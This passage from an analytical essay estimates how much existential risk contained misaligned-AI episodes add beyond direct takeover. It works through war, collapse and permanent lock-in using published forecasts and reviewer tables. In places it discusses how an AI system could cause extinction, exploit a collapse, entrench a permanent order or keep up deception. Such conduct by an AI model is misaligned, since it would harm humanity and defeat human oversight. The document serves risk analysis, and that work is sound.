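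In an online discussion with Ord, a critic doubted that civilization would develop faster the second time, partly because previous generations have burned the most accessible coal and oil. Old blueprints may also call for materials the survivors can't make. Modern computers, for example, would be hard to build without cheap plastics. Even good blueprints cover only the technology the collapsed civilization had, and the survivors would have to advance further than that to be safe. If development takes longer, they would also use up more of other resources, such as the phosphorus in fertilizer, before reaching that point.

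Institutions may be harder to replace than machines. After the Second World War, the United States spent about $150 billion in today's money rebuilding western Europe under the Marshall Plan. 80,000 Hours estimates that recovery from a much larger war could cost tens of trillions of dollars, with fewer intact economies to pay for it.

Civilization could also collapse more than once. Suppose people recover from nine collapses in ten, and every civilization, old or rebuilt, has a 50% chance of collapsing before it reaches lasting safety. After the first collapse, the chance of eventually failing to recover is about 18%, compared with 10% if only one collapse were possible. But a civilization that has never collapsed already has a 9% chance of ending the same way, so the first collapse adds only 9 percentage points, slightly less than the 10 it would add if repeated collapses were impossible.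 Repeated collapses increase the added risk only if the first makes later ones more likely or harder to recover from, as depleted fuels and lost institutions might.

### If advanced AI survives the collapse

Working AI systems would probably help with recovery. Survivors could use a language model on a solar-powered laptop to learn how to purify water or make fertilizer. But they would have trouble making new chips, so this help might run out before they had restored much industry. If AI-controlled factories and robots also survived and could maintain themselves, rebuilding might take decades instead of centuries.

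AI could also prevent recovery. Vermeer argues that an AI system trying to cause extinction would have to keep operating without people, because it would still have work to do after society started to collapse. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, replies that an AI system with control over humanity wouldn't need to hurry, since it could have billions of years to cause extinction.

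That reply is convincing only if the system already has control. In the logistics case, engineers have shut down every copy of the agent. Another misaligned system might exploit the collapse, but a takeover by 2070 would count under premise 5. A system that needed chip factories and power stations would be as badly off as the people. For q, I think the more important effect is on who rules the survivors, since a small group with working AI could dominate everyone else.

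### Whether an order can last forever

A war can also do permanent damage through the political order that follows it. Clare points out that most of the world was autocratic before the Second World War and that the Allied victory helped spread democracy. A victorious dictatorship could instead spread autocracy and use digital surveillance to entrench itself around the world.

Lock-in is permanent by definition, but it is uncertain whether an order that seems locked in will last, and whether it is bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

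No past regime has made its rule permanent. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in* gives one reason, which is that powerful people grow old and die. They can hand power to children or allies, but a lot changes with each handover. Digital people, meaning minds that run as software, would not have to age.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the most detailed case for lasting stability. They argue that computers can store a detailed description of an institution's goals in many places and correct any copying errors before they build up. AGI systems could pursue those goals without dying, retiring or demanding reforms. If the meaning of a goal became unclear, the institution could consult preserved copies of the original minds. If it began with most of the world's economic and military power, no rival could overthrow it. Such an institution might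 last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The argument is simplest if an AI system keeps its goals separate from everything else it learns, because storing them safely is then mostly an engineering problem. If learning can change the goals, they might drift even while every stored file remained intact, so the institution would need other ways to detect and correct the drift.

Space settlement could add another kind of stability. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever held them at the start could keep them indefinitely. The initial owners might trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

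One critic accepts that AGI could make some kinds of lock-in more likely but doubts that groups would remain unchanged and equally powerful over very long periods. The critic is right to distinguish staying unchanged from staying powerful, because an institution might follow its founding document perfectly for a million years while losing influence to others that grew faster. Finnveden and colleagues reduce that problem by assuming that the institution starts with overwhelming power, which a dictator who seizes one country after an AI emergency doesn't have.

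Lock-in by people should be less likely in the contained branch than in worlds where alignment is easy. Premise 3 is true in the contained branch, so aligned AI is hard to build, and a dictator would need aligned AI to rule through it for a million years. Without it, the attempt might fail, or the dictator's own AI might take over. Lock-in by people remains possible because someone could solve the alignment problem after the episode.

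Even a permanent order may not be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Most people would welcome a permanent ban on biological weapons, though it would be a lock-in. A permanent world dictatorship that tortured its citizens would clearly count. The difficult cases are in between, such as a government that let people live comfortably but never allowed them to change its laws or leave Earth.

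One of the higher estimates, an earlier 80,000 Hours figure of 30% for nuclear war, measured the loss of long-term potential, according to a comment on *Nuclear weapons problem profile*. That loss can be as mild as a locked-in AI system having slightly worse values. A war certain to make the future 30% less valuable would cause the same expected loss as a 30% chance of losing everything, but only the second is a 30% chance of existential catastrophe.

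### The conditional probabilities together

Each chance in the table assumes that the event has already happened. The rows that list a ratio divide one published judgment by another, and the forecasters might not accept the result. Only the first row comes directly from a statistical model. q requires subtracting the risk that would have existed anyway, which none of the rows does. None of them comes from a study of wars or collapses that follow an AI emergency.

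| If this happens | Chance of this outcome | Source and date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any war between states | Extinction: at least 0.03% | Braumoeller's model, in 80,000 Hours (2023) | Statistical model |
| A major great-power war | Serious long-term damage: 0.1–4.4% | 80,000 Hours (2023) | Ratio of judgments, partly informed by models |
| Any nuclear war | Existential catastrophe: 0.02–0.05% | 80,000 Hours (2024) | Ratio of judgments |
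| Any nuclear war | Existential catastrophe: 0.2–0.5% | Ord (2020), with 80,000 Hours' chance of war | Ratio of judgments |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | Fewer than 5,000 survivors: 1.9–9.7% | Forecasting Research Institute (2022) | Ratio of median judgments |
| Collapse with 90% dead | Extinction within a generation: "very unlikely" | Rodriguez (2020) | Informed judgment |
| Collapse with 99.99% dead | Extinction within a generation: "fairly unlikely" | Rodriguez (2020) | Informed judgment, with a simple calculation |
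| Collapse of civilization | No recovery: about 10% | Ord, on his 2020 estimates | Working assumption |
| A seemingly permanent political order | No numerical estimate | Finnveden and colleagues (2022) | Argument that lock-in is feasible |

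## How much probability the indirect pathways add

Nobody has published a value for q, so there is no published estimate of how much existential risk contained episodes add. But a few researchers have estimated the probability of AI takeover separately from that of other AI catastrophes. If they counted wars like the one in the logistics case as AI catastrophes, their figure for the other catastrophes is an upper bound on the probability that the indirect pathways add. Most of these estimates are several years old.

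### Takeover and other AI catastrophes

Lifland puts the six premises at 30% and any AI-mediated existential catastrophe at 35–40%, which leaves 5 to 10 percentage points for everything else, including misuse. Contained episodes probably account for little of that. His answers give the contained branch a probability of only 7.9%, so q would have to be nearly two thirds for these episodes to contribute even 5 points, and they couldn't contribute 10.

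In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of different scenarios. They surveyed 135 people in August 2020, and 75 replied. One scenario was a war between humans that would not have ended in catastrophe without developments in AI, which describes the logistics war fairly well. The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. Three of the five involved misaligned AI, and the median total for those three was 50%.

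On these medians, such a war is a fifth to a quarter as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Applying that ratio to Carlsmith's 5.1% gives 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points for war. If all these wars followed a contained episode, q would be 13–16%. But the option also covered wars that people fight with AI weapons, or over AI, when no system has misbehaved.

The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe was broader still. In an online discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader noticed that it seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented had one been built. The researchers had meant to include such cases but agreed that respondents might not have realized this. Respondents also disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one gave a probability of 70% or more.

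In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave another 9% to most humans dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, either because of powerful AI or in the upheaval soon after people build it. A further 15% covered other ways of ruining the future in that period, such as a permanent dystopia. These add up to 46%, slightly more than half of which involves no takeover.

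Christiano's estimate may support less probability for indirect pathways than it seems to, because he didn't say how many of these catastrophes would follow a contained episode, and he treated the death of most people as nearly equivalent to extinction. If survivors recovered nine times out of ten, as Ord assumes for a collapse, the 9 points would shrink to 0.9. Christiano also told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. Another researcher replied with a similar figure for takeover, 24%, but was more sceptical about other catastrophes because they considered the world robust.

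The closest recent successor, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), uses a much lower threshold. It reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts, who answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for power centralization, and 16.6% for competition between developers or states.

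Those four figures add up to 77%, but the sum isn't the chance of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that the categories overlap and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. They also counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

The study is more useful as evidence about how often contained episodes might happen. The experts gave misalignment a roughly 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar episode by 2070. These estimates can't be compared directly because their thresholds are too different and misaligned systems can do damage without seeking power. Still, the experts' answer gives no reason to think that Carlsmith greatly overestimated the chance of an episode.

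Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used a much stricter definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people who disagreed about AI. They counted a collapse only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. This definition covers the logistics war if the survivors never rebuild. It excludes a permanent dictatorship with a working economy, so the study's estimates of 20% and 0.12% don't include the risk of lock-in.

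The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years, which added a halving of the population and very low human well-being to the list of outcomes. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Since the question also changed the deadline, it doesn't show how much the extra outcomes affected the estimates.

### The addition for different values of q

The branch formula adds q times the probability of the contained branch. The table applies this formula to Carlsmith's 2021 figures and to the medians from the Good Judgment study. The added probabilities follow from the premise probabilities, but neither source published them.

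| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pathway | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Contained branch | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Added if q is 1% | 0.08 points | 0.10 points |
| Added if q is 5% | 0.41 points | 0.50 points |
| Added if q is 20% | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |
| q at which indirect risk equals direct risk | 63% | 2.1% |

The indirect pathways add similar amounts to the two estimates in absolute terms, but relative to the direct risk, the additions differ about thirtyfold. If q is 5%, Carlsmith's total rises by 8%, from 5.1% to 5.5%, while the superforecasters' total more than triples, from 0.2% to 0.7%. This relative difference comes mainly from the superforecasters' low figure for premise 5.

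The last row comes from setting the two parts of the formula equal, which gives

q = dc/(1 − d)

The first four premises change the direct and indirect risks by the same factor. For example, doubling the estimated chance of a trillion-dollar episode doubles both risks, so only premises 5 and 6 affect which is larger.

The superforecasters' break-even value would be about 10% instead of 2.1% if measured against their stated total of 1%.

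Their 40% for premise 6 also complicates the comparison, because someone who doubts that permanent rule by AI systems would be an existential catastrophe may also doubt it about permanent rule by a human government. If so, their q for lock-in should be lower than that of someone who gives premise 6 95%.

### The reviewers' answers

Nine people who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy gave a probability for every premise. The last three columns follow from their answers. "None" means that indirect risk would be smaller than direct risk even if every contained episode led to an existential catastrophe.

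| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All six | Contained branch | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.004% | 0.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 32% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 80% |
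| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12.7% | 90% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 5.2% | None |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 7.9% | None |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 0.4% | None |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 2.3% | None |

Aschenbrenner thought people would find it relatively easy to correct misaligned systems unless AI capabilities rose extremely fast or many systems kept up the same deception for a long time. He also thought uncorrected systems might have values only subtly different from ours. Both views lower the estimate of direct risk, and the first also raises the probability of the contained branch.

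Kokotajlo thought disempowerment was very likely once misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, so his contained branch is small despite his pessimism. If q were 20%, that branch would add less than half a percentage point. His stated total was 65%, well above the product of his answers for the individual premises.

The anonymous reviewer's total was only about 2%, but contained episodes hardly matter on these answers either. This reviewer gave misaligned AI a 10% chance of doing a trillion dollars of damage and, if that happened, a 90% chance of going on to disempower humanity. So a low estimate of takeover doesn't always come with a high probability of contained episodes. That probability depends on whether the forecaster expects people to prevent the first disaster or to recover from it.

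The indirect pathways would not add very much to any reviewer's estimate. Levinstein has the largest contained branch, and a q of 5% would add about 0.6 percentage points to his total. The median contained branch among the nine is 4.2%, and the same q would add 0.2 points.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, reports a survey of 42 people who answered a similar list of questions. The survey had no 2070 deadline, assumed that someone had built AGI, and excluded cases where people deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe and puts another 16.2% in the contained branch.

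### An illustrative value of q

One way to choose q is to estimate how much an episode raises the chance of each bad event and how often that event would be an existential catastrophe. The inputs below are guesses to illustrate the calculation. To avoid double counting, the second row covers only collapses without a great-power war, and the third covers only lock-ins that follow neither a great-power war nor a collapse.

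| Event | Extra chance after an episode | Chance that it is an existential catastrophe | Added to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | 4 points | 5% | 0.2 points |
| Collapse | 2 points | 5% | 0.1 points |
| Lock-in | 3 points | 40% | 1.2 points |
| Total | | | 1.5 points |

A q of 1.5% adds 0.12 percentage points to Carlsmith's total, raising it from 5.1% to about 5.3%. It adds 0.15 points to the superforecasters' total, raising it from 0.2% to nearly 0.4%.

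Lock-in accounts for four fifths of q, although war has the higher probability in the table. Someone who worries about contained episodes mainly because they could lead to nuclear war may therefore be focusing on the smaller part of the risk.

There is some evidence for the first two rows. Figures from 80,000 Hours imply a 0.1–4.4% chance that a great-power war does lasting damage, and Ord assumes that 10% of collapses are permanent. With those numbers instead, q is 1.4–1.6%, almost the same as before.

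No similar evidence exists for the 40%, which is the least well-supported input and has by far the most effect on q. If it were 10%, q would be 0.6%, and if it were 80%, q would be 2.7%.

The 40% also depends on what "lock-in" means. If it includes any leader who uses the emergency to end elections in one country, an extra 3 points might be reasonable, but 40% is far too high. If it means one government controlling all the most advanced AI in the world, 40% is easier to defend, but 3 points looks high. A forecaster who takes the 3 points from the broad meaning and the 40% from the narrow one will overestimate q.

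Suppose an episode adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a national dictatorship, and 1% of those dictatorships become permanent and worldwide. Lock-in then adds only 0.03 points, and q falls to about 0.3%.

In the earlier version of the logistics case, the agent raised the chance of a civilization-ending war from 4% to 6%. That increase of 2 percentage points, from war alone, is ten times the 0.2 points here. Both figures could be right, because q is an average over all contained episodes, and few of them would leave two nuclear-armed neighbours on alert.

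Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study estimated a probability defined similarly to q. They forecast the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In quick forecasts, the concerned group's median was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In another version of the question, which participants spent about an hour on, the median was instead lower if the disaster happened (17%) than if it didn't (23%).

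The sceptics' estimates rose both times, from 0.1% to 0.3% in the quick version and from 0.1% to 1.3% in the longer one. None of these differences is an estimate of q, because they include later takeovers, which belong in premise 5. Participants also seem to have considered both what such disasters would cause and what they would reveal about AI. But if a group's answer can change direction between two versions of a question, a forecaster's first guess about the sign of q isn't very reliable.

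### Setting the first two premises to 100%

Carlsmith gave 65% for the first premise and 80% for the second in 2021, before companies had built capable AI agents. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and they compete hard to build better ones. A forecaster in December 2026 could reasonably set both premises to 100%, though one could still argue about whether these agents are advanced and strategically aware enough to be APS systems.

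With his other figures unchanged, the direct risk is then 9.9% and the contained branch is 15.6%. Each percentage point of q adds 0.16 points instead of 0.08, and the illustrative q of 1.5% adds 0.23 points. The superforecasters' direct risk rises to 0.3% and their contained branch to 13.8%. The break-even values don't change, because the first two premises cancel out.

The new direct risk is close to the "greater than 10%" that Carlsmith gave in 2022, but he may have reached that figure differently. Updating only the first two premises would also be odd, because if APS systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers have less time to solve alignment beforehand, and more years remain for both contained episodes and takeovers. He expected his numbers to rise if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems exist.

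These changes could make the contained branch larger or smaller. If a forecaster sets the first two premises to 100% and raises premise 5 from 40% to 60%, the direct risk is 14.8% and the contained branch is 10.4%. The illustrative q would then add 0.16 points, less than before the change to premise 5.

### What could change the results

The reviewers' table avoids the problem of multiplied medians because each row uses one person's answers. But it covers only nine people, and Open Philanthropy did not choose them as a representative sample.

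Uncertainty about q also matters. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that when people are unsure of a probability by orders of magnitude, a single average hides how many possible worlds are low-risk. Its best estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 1.6%, far below the 18.7% from multiplying the survey's averages. Suppose a forecaster thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The middle value, 1%, adds 0.08 percentage points to Carlsmith's total, while the average, 3.7%, adds 0.30. The average is the right value to use for the total, even though q is probably lower.

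Shared causes are a further complication, since q has to describe the kind of world where contained episodes tend to happen.

The calculations also leave out episodes that do less than $1 trillion of damage. On Carlsmith's figures, premise 4 is the first to fail in 7.3% of worlds. If a fifth of those worlds had a serious smaller episode with a q of 1.5%, they would add 0.02 percentage points. The superforecasters put the share of such worlds at 31.3%, because they thought most failures would stay below the threshold. On their figures, the same assumptions would add 0.09 points, more than half of what the larger episodes add.

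Finally, q could be negative. A value of −1% would barely change Carlsmith's total but would roughly halve the superforecasters' 0.2%. If q were below −2.1%, the superforecasters' total would be negative, meaning that contained episodes prevented more existential risk than takeovers caused. But an episode can't prevent more risk than there would have been without it. If all other existential risk in the comparison world is 1%, q can range from −1% to 99%.
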